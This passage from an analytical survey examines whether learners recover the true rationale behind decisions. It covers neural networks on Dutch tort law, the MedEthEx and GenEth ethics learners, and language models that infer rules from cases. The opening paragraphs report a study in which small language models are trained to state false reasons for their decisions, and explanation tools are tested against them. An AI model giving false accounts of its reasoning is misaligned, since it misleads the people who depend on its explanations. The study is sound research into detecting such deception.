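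The largest of these tests measured whether a tool's output helps predict what a model will do. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to apply a different hidden rule to cases with ten facts. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the facts. They trained some copies to state their true rule when asked for a reason, some to state a false rule about unrelated facts, and some to give no reason.

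For each copy, a stronger language model saw ten decided cases, sometimes with the output of one explanation tool, and tried to state the rule. Another model applied that rule to 90 new cases, and the researchers counted how many of the copy's decisions it predicted. When the copy gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. When it gave false reasons or none, the best tools raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. These were gradient methods, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the input. Several tools meant to read the copy's internal activity did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools' output mostly reflected which facts the case contained and their values, whether or not the decision depended on them.

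Zhong and colleagues gave a separate score for whether the written rule named the right facts, because naming them takes much less information than recovering the whole rule. A tree that uses four facts has 15 branching points, and each can have its own threshold. Someone who knew all four facts would still have to find those thresholds and work out how the branches fit together.

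## Dutch tort law: a real statute with exceptions

Steging and colleagues also tested their networks on a real statute, the part of the Dutch civil code that governs compensation for wrongful damage. The decisions are still artificial, because a program generates them from a formal version of the statute. Unlike the invented welfare benefit, in which no two conditions share a fact, the statute has exceptions, and one of its facts can count both for and against the person who claims compensation.

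### The two articles

Under Article 6:162, a person who commits an unlawful act must repair the damage that someone else suffers from it, if the act can be imputed to the person who committed it. Zheng and Verheij, in *Rules, Cases and Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Law*, give the example of John, who visits Mary and clumsily knocks over an antique vase worth 900 euros. John's act caused Mary damage. It was unlawful because it violated her property right, and it is imputable to John because it was his fault, so he has to pay.

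An act can be unlawful on three grounds: it violates a right, a statutory duty, or an unwritten rule of proper social conduct. The Dutch Supreme Court recognized the third ground in 1919, in a case against a printer named Cohen, who had bribed an employee of his competitor Lindenbaum for business information. Cohen had violated neither a right nor a statutory duty, but the court held him liable.

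Dutch tort law also has three grounds for imputing an act to somebody: fault, law and common opinion. The law allows courts, for example, to impute a harmful act to a person with a disability who was not at fault. Common opinion covers cases like one from 1983, in which a driver swerved to avoid a deer and hit an oncoming car. The Supreme Court held the driver liable despite finding no fault.

Under one of the statute's two exceptions, an act is not unlawful if there was a justification for it, such as an order from a police officer. In the statute's text, this exception applies to all three grounds of unlawfulness. *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases* (Verheij, 2017) follows a common view among Dutch lawyers and applies it only to violations of rights and statutory duties, because conduct counts as improper only if it has no justification.

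The other exception, in Article 6:163, is that there is no duty to repair damage if the violated norm was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. For instance, a dentist who loses patients to an unlicensed competitor cannot base a claim on the missing licence, because licensing exists to protect patients. Verheij applies this exception only to statutory duties.

### The formal rule

Steging and colleagues turned Verheij's analysis into a ground-truth rule with five conditions:

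dut ⇔ c1 ∧ c2 ∧ c3 ∧ c4 ∧ c5

Here "dut" is the duty to repair the damage. The conditions depend on ten yes-or-no facts.

| Condition | Formula | When it is met |
|---|---|---|
| c1: causation | cau | The act caused the damage |
| c2: imputability | ift ∨ ila ∨ ico | The act is imputable through fault, law or common opinion |
| c3: unlawfulness | vun ∨ (vst ∧ ¬jus) ∨ (vrt ∧ ¬jus) | The act violated an unwritten rule, or it violated a statutory duty or a right without justification |
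| c4: damage | dmg | Somebody suffered damage |
| c5: purpose | ¬(vst ∧ ¬prp) | The act violated no statutory duty, or it violated one that was meant to prevent such damage |

John's case meets all five conditions. If he had a justification for breaking the vase, the violation of Mary's right would no longer make his act unlawful, so c3 would fail and he would owe nothing. If he had also violated an unwritten rule, c3 would still hold, because a justification has no effect on that ground. Defeasible logic expresses this kind of exception by having one rule override another.

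Violation of a statutory duty (vst) appears in two conditions. It helps the claimant under c3 by making the act unlawful, but defeats the claim under c5 if the duty had a different purpose.

The original papers contain two errors. Steging and colleagues swap the names of c2 and c3 in the text of both 2021 papers and their 2023 guide to the data, calling c2 "unlawfulness" and c3 "imputability". Verheij's list of abbreviations defines "prp" as the absence of the protective purpose, which would reverse the exception in c5. Zheng and Verheij's list defines it correctly.

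The formal rule also departs from Dutch case law in at least one case. In the 1958 Spitfire case, a military aircraft damaged a power line and a textile factory lost its electricity. According to Zheng and Verheij, the State violated a statutory duty that was not meant to protect the factory. The court awarded compensation anyway, because the State had also violated an unwritten rule by creating a dangerous situation. Under the formula, condition c5 fails whenever someone violates a statutory duty that was not meant to protect the injured party, whatever else they did, so the State would have had no duty to pay.

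The mismatch probably arose when Steging and colleagues extended Verheij's model. Verheij had assumed for simplicity that an act is unlawful on only one ground at a time, so a case like Spitfire could not occur in his model. The extended dataset contains every combination of facts, including 28 in which c5 is the only obstacle and the act also violated an unwritten rule. A learner that recovered the ground-truth rule perfectly would decide all 28 against the claimant, contrary to the reasoning in Spitfire.

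### Listing every possible case

Ten yes-or-no facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, few enough to list them all. Damage and causation must both be present for a duty to arise. Of the eight combinations of fault, law and common opinion, seven make the act imputable. The other five facts have 32 combinations, and 16 of these satisfy both c3 and c5. The number of cases with a duty to repair is therefore:

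1 × 1 × 7 × 16 = 112

The other 912 cases create no duty. Some of the 1,024 cases could not occur in real life, such as the 256 in which the act caused damage that nobody suffered.

Steging and colleagues built one test set for imputability and another for unlawfulness. For the first, they kept the 16 combinations that satisfy c3 and c5 and paired each with all eight combinations of fault, law and common opinion. This gives 128 cases, of which 112 create a duty and 16 do not. For the second, they varied the facts behind c3 but had to exclude the combinations that violate c5. They paired each of the remaining 24 combinations, out of 32, with the seven ways of being imputable. This gives 168 cases, of which 112 create a duty and 56 do not.

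These sizes show that the test sets are named correctly and that the text reverses the names. A test set that varied the facts in c3 would have 168 cases. The one called Imputability has 128, so it must test fault, law and common opinion.

### The experiment

The networks had the same three shapes as in the welfare experiments, but with ten inputs instead of 64. Steging and colleagues trained them on either 5,000 or 500 cases, half of which involved a duty to repair, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

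They describe the larger training set as containing all possible cases, many of them more than once. The smaller one contained 362 of the 1,024 possible cases (35.35%), exactly the number that would result from including all 112 cases with a duty and 250 different cases without one.

The "general" test set below has 5,000 cases, half of them with a duty, and the "unique" test set has each possible case once. The first six rows give average accuracy in per cent. The last two give the scores that two defective models would get, calculated from the formulas.

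| Training cases | Hidden layers | General | Unique | Unlawfulness | Imputability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | One | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | Two | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | Three | 99.86 | 99.76 | 99.67 | 99.50 |
| 500 | One | 98.45 | 97.24 | 92.80 | 91.22 |
| 500 | Two | 99.03 | 98.27 | 95.71 | 94.38 |
| 500 | Three | 98.23 | 96.83 | 92.96 | 91.45 |
| Model that ignores only imputability | | 99.12 | 98.44 | 100 | 87.50 |
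| Model that always finds a duty | | 50.00 | 10.94 | 66.67 | 87.50 |

With 5,000 training cases, the networks with one and two hidden layers decided every possible case correctly in all 50 runs. They therefore met the strict requirement for recovering a rationale, at least in their decisions. Nobody can check that requirement exhaustively for the welfare benefit. But the networks had seen the answers during training, and Steging and colleagues note that a lookup table would probably do just as well. The result still shows that networks of this size can represent the whole rule, including its exceptions.

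With 500 training cases, accuracy on the general test set was still between 98% and 99%. On the imputability set it fell to between 91% and 94%, only a few points above the 87.5% that a model would score by always finding a duty. Steging and colleagues concluded that the networks had "largely ignored the concept of imputability".

### How many claims the networks wrongly granted

To support this conclusion, they report that the three-layer networks had an average output of 0.875 on the 16 cases in which the act was not imputable, where the correct output was 0. They take this to mean that the networks found a duty in 87.5% of these cases.

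That figure does not fit the reported accuracy. If the networks had wrongly found a duty in 14 of the 16 cases and made no other mistakes, they would have scored 114 out of 128, or 89.1%, instead of 91.45%. Outputs between 0 and 1 cannot explain the difference. A network finds no duty when its output is below 0.5, so if the outputs average 0.875, at least three-quarters of them must be wrong, and accuracy can be no higher than 90.6%.

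The figures for unlawfulness are even more inconsistent. The average output on the 56 lawful acts was 0.018, which implies an accuracy of almost 99% or higher, but the reported accuracy is 92.96%. Both the short and long versions of the paper contain this discrepancy. Since 0.875 is exactly 14/16 and 0.018 is 1/56 after rounding, the outputs may come from a single network rather than an average over 50.

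The accuracies are probably more reliable, because they agree with one another. The one-layer networks got about 28 (2.76%) of the 1,024 unique cases wrong. If all 28 were among the 912 cases without a duty, the error rate for those cases would be 3.1%. Such cases make up half of the general test set, so accuracy on that set would be 98.45%, which is exactly the reported figure. The same calculation matches the reported accuracies of the other two networks to within 0.01 percentage points, so nearly all the mistakes must have been claims that the networks should have refused.

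On that basis, one can work out how many of the 16 non-imputable claims each kind of network granted:

- One hidden layer: about 11 (70%)
- Two hidden layers: about 7 (45%)
- Three hidden layers: about 11 (68%)

Two of the three kinds of network granted most of these claims, and the third granted nearly half. The networks did better on unlawfulness, granting 13% to 22% of the 56 claims about lawful acts.

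The results look worse for cases the networks had not seen in training. On average, a training set of 500 would have included about four of the 16 non-imputable claims. If the one-layer and three-layer networks learned to refuse those four, they must have granted about 95% of the other twelve. They may have memorized a few refusals without learning the condition behind them.

### Why so few cases reveal the error

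Steging and colleagues do not explain why the networks failed on imputability in particular. Noise features cannot be the reason, because there were none. The difficulty of the condition cannot be the reason either, because "at least one of three" is much easier to represent than the thresholds and either-or condition of the welfare benefit.

Counting, for each condition, the cases that fail only that condition suggests an answer. The papers do not report the counts in the table, which follow from the formulas. The third column gives the average number of such cases among the 250 refusals in the smaller training set, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model that ignores the condition but is otherwise perfect.

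| Condition | Cases that fail it alone | Expected among 250 refusals | Accuracy on the general test set if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 112 | 31 | 93.9% |
| Damage | 112 | 31 | 93.9% |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | 15 | 96.9% |
| Purpose | 42 | 12 | 97.7% |
| Imputability | 16 | 4 | 99.1% |

Only 16 of the 912 refused claims fail solely because the act was not imputable, so a network could ignore this condition and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. In about 35 of the refused claims in the training set, the act would not be imputable, but about 31 of those claims would also fail for another reason.

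The mixed-failure data for the welfare benefit has the same problem, but the cause here is different. Single failures make up 338 of the 912 refusals in the tort data (37%), so they are not rare overall. Imputability is rarely the only condition that fails, because any of three facts satisfies it and the program draws the refusals evenly from all possible combinations.

Courts see some combinations of facts more often than others, so the imputability condition could be easier or harder for a network to learn from actual judgments, depending on how often it decides real disputes.

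Steging and colleagues do not report training on single failures for tort law, although it had helped with the welfare benefit. The effect would be hard to test because only 16 cases depend on imputability alone. If all 16 were in the training data, none would be left to test whether a network had learned the condition or memorized the answers.

### Symbolic learners and the tort data

No published experiment appears to have trained a symbolic rule learner on this dataset. In their guide to the data, Steging and colleagues suggest using it for rule mining and inductive logic programming, but the earlier uses of Dutch tort law they list are all studies of legal argument or their own work with networks. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) compares decision trees with a method of arguing from past cases, using the mixed-failure benefit data released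 alongside the tort data. The two were about equally accurate, but the comparison did not thoroughly evaluate their rationale.

The closest work uses other examples by Verheij. He represents an area of law as a short list of possible situations, with normal ones ranked above exceptional ones. His list for tort law has 16 situations, and in the first, nobody has suffered damage. A conclusion holds by default if it is true in the highest-ranked situation that fits the known facts. So if an act violated a right, one may conclude that it was unlawful until a justification comes to light.

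Bei, Pomerenke and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments*, tried to learn such arguments from two of Verheij's other papers, one of which includes a small model of the presumption of innocence. Their own program, Pruned Search, found all of Verheij's arguments, along with quite a few others that were correct but often irrelevant. They also wrote a version of HeRO, the learner of defeasible rules that Johnston and Governatori had tried on the welfare benefit. It produced a shorter list, but one of its rules was that a defendant is by default innocent and that there is evidence. The model contained two situations, and evidence was present in the only one that mentioned it.

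The tort rule should suit a symbolic learner better than the benefit did. It has no numbers and no count condition, and six short rules are enough to identify every claim that fails:

1. The act did not cause the damage.
2. Nobody suffered damage.
3. The act is not imputable through fault, law or common opinion.
4. There was a justification, and the act violated no unwritten rule.
5. The act violated no right, no statutory duty and no unwritten rule.
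6. The act violated a statutory duty that was not meant to prevent such damage.

The scarcity of decisive cases would affect these learners too. Once the other five rules were in place, adding the third would correct only about four decisions in a training set of 500. HeRO could still add it, but CN2 might reject it because a pattern in so few cases could be due to chance.

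## Moral principles learned from ethicists' judgments

In the welfare and tort experiments, the researchers knew the rule because they had written it. Ethics has no such agreed rule, but ethicists often agree on what to do in particular cases. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed two programs that infer a general principle from these agreed verdicts. MedEthEx handles one medical dilemma, while GenEth handles any dilemma between two actions.

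Both programs build on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are obligations, such as keeping promises or avoiding harm, that a stronger duty can override. Ross left it to intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that people could then rationalize whatever they felt like doing, and propose using inductive logic programming to learn the priorities from cases.

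### How MedEthEx scores a refusal of treatment

MedEthEx concerns a competent adult who has refused a recommended treatment. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for fully satisfying it. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not, for example because the patient has misunderstood the situation, is under pressure from others or has an irrational fear that will probably pass.

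The program represents a case by subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. A health worker can try again to persuade him or accept his refusal. Trying again scores +2 on avoiding harm, +2 on doing good and −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores −2, −2 and +2. The verdict is that the worker should accept, so the program represents the case as (−4, −4, 3). Swapping the two actions gives (4, 4, −3), which the program uses as a negative example.

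MedEthEx learned from four cases and their four negatives:

| Case | Patient | Verdict | Harm, good, autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses the life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| 2 | Refuses relief from some symptoms of a passing virus because of a false rumour | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| 3 | Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, wrongly convinced that he has no cancer | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
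| 4 | Refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

### The learned principle

A principle consists of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences, and one action is better than another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the learning procedure step by step:

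1. The program starts with one clause whose minimums are as low as possible, so that it accepts every positive and negative case.
2. It raises the minimums until the clause accepts no negative case.
3. If the clause now rejects some positive cases, the program adds another clause and raises its minimums until it accepts no negative case but at least one of the remaining positive ones.
4. It repeats this until the clauses together accept every positive case.

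MedEthEx produced four clauses, one from each training case. "Any" marks a minimum so low that it excludes nothing.

| Clause | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | At least 3 |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| 3 | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| 4 | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

As Anderson and colleagues state the learned principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

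For the man who refuses the antibiotic, accepting his decision differs from trying again by (−4, −4, 3), which satisfies clause 1. The reverse difference, (4, 4, −3), satisfies no clause, because none allows an autonomy difference of −3. The worker should therefore accept his decision, even though he will probably die. If he had refused because of a false rumour, the autonomy difference would be 2 instead of 3. Trying again would then satisfy clauses 3 and 4, and accepting would satisfy none.

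### The fourteen remaining cases

MedEthEx learned from four of 18 possible cases. The harm at stake and the loss of benefit could each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal could be fully autonomous or not (3 × 3 × 2 = 18). Anderson and colleagues report that the principle it learned also covered the other 14 cases. The correct verdicts came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The researchers considered their ethicist's views representative of a general consensus, but they describe no outside panel.

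In nine of the 18 cases the refusal is fully autonomous and the worker should accept it. The table shows the principle's verdicts for the other nine.

| Harm from accepting | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| Some | Try again | Try again (case 3) | Try again |
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

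The training cases alone do not determine this table. A rival principle that weighs harm and lost benefit equally gives the same verdicts on all four. It assigns one point each for some harm and some lost benefit, and two each for severe harm and great lost benefit, and it challenges a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the total is at least two. It differs from MedEthEx's principle on only one of the other cases, in which accepting the refusal would cause some harm but no loss of benefit. An example might be a patient who turns down a dressing for a minor wound because of a false rumour. The worker should try again under MedEthEx's principle but accept the refusal under the rival.

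The rival would therefore score 13 out of 14 on the remaining cases. But it contradicts the finding Anderson and colleagues considered philosophically interesting, that violating the duty to avoid harm carries more weight than violating the duty to do good. Among the 18 cases, the two principles give different verdicts only on patients like the one with the minor wound. If an ethicist judged that case independently, the verdict rules out the rival. The paper does not report whether the ethicist saw the learned principle beforehand.

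The choice of training cases also helped. Cases 2 and 4 differ only in how much benefit the patient would lose, so they mark the boundary between accepting and trying again, much as single-failure cases do for the welfare benefit. Four cases drawn at random from the 18 would include both about 4% of the time, so whoever picked the training cases probably knew roughly where the boundary was.

Even a perfect score on all 18 cases does not settle which principle is right for other cases. In all 18, any harm or benefit at stake favours treatment, so the duties to avoid harm and to do good never conflict. Suppose a patient refuses an amputation that would stop a deadly infection but greatly reduce his quality of life, and his refusal is not fully autonomous. Trying again differs from accepting by (4, −4, −2), which satisfies clause 3, and accepting differs from trying again by (−4, 4, 2), which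 satisfies clause 4. By the clauses, each action is therefore better than the other. The paraphrase in words agrees with the clauses on all 18 cases, but in this case it implies only that the worker should try again.

### GenEth and its panel of ethicists

In GenEth, an ethicist enters a case, names the morally relevant features and says which action is better. The program starts without a fixed list of duties. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. The features, which are an important part of any rationale, therefore come from the expert, as the reasons did in Možina's experiment.

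One of the examples in *GenEth* concerns a car that can take control from its driver. From six cases, the program learned that one action is better than another if at least one of these statements is true:

- It is better at staying in the lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit and at most one point worse at preventing harm.
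- It is at most one point worse on each of four duties: staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the program's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about four subjects: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%.

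About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the program necessarily fits, and the total combines them with the new ones. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%), with rates ranging from 75% to 89%. The only pass mark Anderson and Anderson set was a "significant number" of matching answers. They stress that a majority agreed with the program on every question, and they expected clearer wording to improve the result.

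The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refusals of treatment, the dilemma for which MedEthEx had relied on a general consensus. Anderson and Anderson suggest that autonomous systems are less likely to handle such a sensitive matter. But the disagreement still weakens the earlier assumption that one project ethicist's judgments represent the profession's.

### What agreement with experts proves

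A high score shows that a principle gives acceptable verdicts on the test dilemmas, but not that it has the same structure as the ethicists' own reasoning, or that their reasoning follows a single principle at all. Without a ground-truth rule, nobody can tell which duty GenEth has missed unless an ethicist notices a wrong verdict.

The Andersons want an explicit principle that ethicists can read, test and correct, and they do not claim to have uncovered a hidden rule. Their method follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise either when the two conflict. A system that acts on the resulting principle can justify each action by citing the relevant clause and the cases behind it. The Andersons also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. On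 this view, several principles can fit the same verdicts without harm, because ethicists can adopt one they find acceptable and revise it when a new case counts against it.

This is a reasonable aim, but the panel did not test it, because the ethicists chose between actions and did not assess the clauses. Reading the clauses may not be enough either, as the driving principle shows. In one of its six training cases, a person stands in the road, the driver has not braked and the car cannot change lanes. Suppose instead that the next lane is free and the car could take control and swerve. Under the principle, taking control is preferable because it prevents harm, but leaving the driver in control is also preferable because the car stays in its lane. GenEth treats two actions as equally good when each is preferable to the other, so under this principle swerving is no better than hitting the person.

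Every clause looks sensible on its own, and the fault appears only when two of them conflict. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything a driving system should do, and adding this case would force the program to change the clause about lanes. Because the clauses are readable, the fault could be found with a little arithmetic once somebody had thought of the case.

A more basic criticism of such tests is that a moral dilemma may have no known solution, so agreement may measure only how well the program imitates its judges. By contrast, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing one critique, describes the original Turing test as measuring whether a machine could find the known solution to a closed problem.

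The choice of judges can affect which moral principles a model learns. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave standard morality questionnaires to Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral judgments. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to reflect the moral principles associated with the demographic groups that had supplied the judgments. They questioned whether this was desirable. A panel of ethicists could pass on its own shared assumptions in the same way, and a high agreement rate would not reveal them.

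Researchers can partly check a readable moral principle by comparing its predictions with a neural network's. If the network predicts new decisions much better, the principle is probably missing something. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) makes this comparison on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. The comparison needs far more decisions than a panel of five can provide.

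### Experiments with planted moral rules

A stricter test would generate the verdicts from a known moral principle, as the welfare experiments did. No published experiment appears to have done this for inductive logic programming with duties that override one another. Recent studies have instead generated verdicts from known numerical weights for each moral consideration.

The largest is about who should receive humanitarian aid when there is not enough for everyone. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, created an artificial population whose members belong to hidden moral types, with regional differences and biases. Each option has a score on seven ethical criteria. The model combines eight sets of weights, in proportions that depend on facts about the participant such as language and country. It adds up an option's weighted scores, with a small correction, to get its utility *u*, and then predicts:

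probability of choosing option *a* = exp(*u*ₐ) / sum of exp(*u*) over all options

The population made about 98 million usable choices. The model was trained without the planted weights, but it ranked all seven criteria in the correct order. The cosine similarity between the learned and planted weights was 0.997, where 1 means identical proportions. The model recovered the hidden types less accurately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.671, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It also overestimated one of the regional differences.

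The model predicted only 70.6% of individual choices. Nowak attributes this to randomness deliberately built into the choices, which no model could predict. The model still found nearly the right weights, whereas Bench-Capon's networks were much more accurate but learned a poor rationale. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned the right rationale.

The names of the criteria and the planted values will remain secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing future participants, so outsiders cannot yet check the comparison. Nowak has not trained the model on real data and expects the real study to provide only several thousand comparisons for each group of participants.

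The planted rule also had a form that suited the model, since both consist mainly of weights. Anderson and colleagues argued that weights cannot express how duties interact, and two of their patients show why. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be the weights of avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. Accepting the religious patient's refusal requires the first inequality below, and trying again with the cancer patient requires the second:

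3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*)

*h* + *g* > *a*

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 4(*h* + *g*) > 4*a*, so 3*a* would have to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. But this problem comes from the scoring, and with one extra yes-or-no score for full autonomy, suitable weights can reproduce all 18 of MedEthEx's verdicts. The principle could then be stated as a set of weights or as a set of clauses, and these two quite different statements would give the same verdict in every case of the dilemma.

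Real people may not fit either form. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about allocating kidneys, points out that the standard methods assume people have stable preferences, often with linear weights. An artificial population can be designed to satisfy that assumption.

Smaller experiments also use artificial participants. *From Weights to Words* (2026) simulates 50 people who care strongly about a few qualities and make noisy choices in moral dilemmas. It scores the fitted models on how well they predict further choices, although the true weights are known. *BoxingGym* (2025), a collection of tests for automated scientific discovery, includes a simulated participant whose moral preferences are numbers between −1 and 1. The learner can make up its own dilemmas and ask the participant to decide them, so it could request the rare cases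 where different principles lead to different decisions.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) generated preferences from known rules written in words, had a language model write principles to explain them, and measured how well a model following those principles reproduced the original preferences. In a follow-up, *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), the original method reproduced 92% of the preferences in an artificial dataset, and an improved version reproduced 94%. Principles unrelated to the data, such as preferring cats to dogs, still reproduced 62.5%, so some of the agreement may have come from the model's existing preferences rather than the principles.

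## Language models that infer a rule from decided cases

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. It can read a list of decided cases described in ordinary words and, like a symbolic rule learner, write out a rule that explains them. It can also decide new cases directly, as a neural network does.

Researchers give language models three tasks that are easy to confuse. In rule application, the model receives a rule and decides a new case. In explanation, it gives reasons for an existing decision. In rule inference, it receives only decided cases and must work out the rule that connects them, which makes this the only one of the three tasks that tests whether a model can recover a rationale.

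### Applying a rule and explaining a decision

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests how well language models apply a rule, using puzzles about witness testimony. The rule in every puzzle is to believe a witness unless another witness testifies that they are lying. For example, Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and the model has to answer whether to believe that the train is late. A program generates each puzzle from a graph of arguments that attack one another, so the correct answer is always known and the puzzles can be any length.

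In the simplest puzzles, each witness accuses the one before. On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o (May 2024) answered 72% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) 77%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 52%. o1-preview (September 2024), a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, solved all 75 chains it received.

Other puzzles had several chains attacking the first witness, and the correct answer to 91% of these puzzles was "no". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the six models that attempted the full set, at 87%, which is worse than always answering "no". o1-preview made 22 mistakes on 262 of these puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong.

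The models sometimes gave reasons that clearly contradicted the rule. GPT-4o mini (July 2024) accepted Alice's word because nothing supported Bob's accusation, although the rule requires no support. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024), which failed on long sequences even when given a step-by-step procedure for checking whether all the numbers were positive.

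Inferring a rule is usually harder than applying one. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games with unstated rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) beat 18 games when it had to discover the rules and 69 when it was given them. *CL-bench* (2026) found a much smaller gap. Models solved about 6% fewer of the tasks that required them to discover a pattern in data. On one group of these tasks, which used experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% (both November 2025).

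*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested 20 language models on refusals under seven known rule systems and found that an explanation can cite a true reason and still mislead the person who acts on it. Suppose a man of 62 with £4,000 is refused the hospital-visiting benefit, and a model correctly tells him that he has too much capital. If he spends half of it and applies again, the office will refuse him because of his age. The models' advice failed more often when a refusal had more independent reasons. Asking the models for every rule that applied substantially reduced these failures.

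### One model, two scores

An experimenter can score a language model that infers a rule in two ways. They can compare the rule it states with the ground-truth rule, as with the output of CN2 or HeRO. They can also test its decisions on the same dedicated test sets used for neural networks. The two scores can differ because a language model can decide a case without following the rule it stated.

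Suppose a model reads 200 decided claims for the welfare benefit and states a rule with six conditions. Five are correct, but the sixth sets the pensionable age at 60 for everybody. The experimenter then asks the model to decide five new claims. All five applicants meet every condition that the table does not mention.

| Applicant | Ground-truth rule | Rule the model states | Model's own decision |
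|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 58 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Woman of 62 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Man of 62 | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Man of 66 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Woman of 66, living 70 miles from an in-patient | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The stated rule and the model's own decisions are each right about four of the five applicants. The model correctly refuses the man of 62, perhaps because he resembles refused men in the claims it has read, although he qualifies under its stated rule. It states the distance condition correctly but pays the woman who lives too far away. Someone who checked only the stated rule would conclude that the model had found the distance condition and missed the effect of sex, while someone who checked only the decisions would conclude that it had found the effect of sex and missed the distance condition.

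### When the decisions are better than the stated rule

None of the published experiments described here used the welfare benefit, but one measured both scores on similar rules. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) generated 48 abstract rules for cases with seven or eight facts, each low, medium or high. Each rule tested at most four facts. A third of the rules required every test to succeed, a third required at least one success, and the rest set a condition on how many tests succeeded. The models were told which of these forms to look for.

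Each model saw 100 or 200 decided cases. Liu and colleagues checked that only one possible rule fit these cases, so missing evidence could not explain a model's failure, as it could when CN2 missed the men's pension age. The model then decided new cases directly. It also stated its rule, and the researchers applied that rule to the same new cases. The cases were split evenly between the two outcomes, so guessing would score 50%.

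The models tested were Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024, and Mistral Small 24B, from January 2025. The table gives the range over the four models.

| Form of rule | Accuracy of direct decisions | Accuracy of the stated rule | Stated rules equivalent to the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test must succeed | 72–83% | 52–63% | 0–6% |
| One success is enough | 69–80% | 50–51% | 0% |
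| Count condition | 67–73% | 51–53% | 0% |

The stated rules were hardly better than guessing, mainly because they included nearly every fact. Cases had 7.5 facts on average, and the models' rules included between 6.6 and 7.5 of them. When passing one test is enough, a rule that tests every fact accepts almost everybody. No rule included exactly the right facts. Qwen's rules were still equivalent to the true one in 6% of cases where every test had to succeed, which is possible because an extra test has no effect if it accepts all three levels.

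The four models' direct decisions were also wrong at least one time in six, whereas Bench-Capon's networks were about 99% accurate while ignoring two conditions. All four models are fairly old, and none is a reasoning model. Asking them to reason step by step or to revise their answers did not reliably help.

To find out why the models failed, Liu and colleagues gave them parts of the answer. Naming the relevant facts raised the share of correct rules to between 19% and 84% for rules that required every test to succeed, but the share stayed at zero for the other two forms. When the models were also told which levels of each fact counted as a success, they stated nearly all the rules correctly, except for some count conditions. For every form but count conditions, though, the two hints together give the complete rule, so the model only has to repeat it.

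In a more informative variation on this test, the researchers added one wrong level to each fact in the description, and the share of correct rules fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule form. Mistral's share, for example, fell from 100% to 16% where one success was enough. The models apparently copied the faulty description, even though the decided cases they were given contradicted it.

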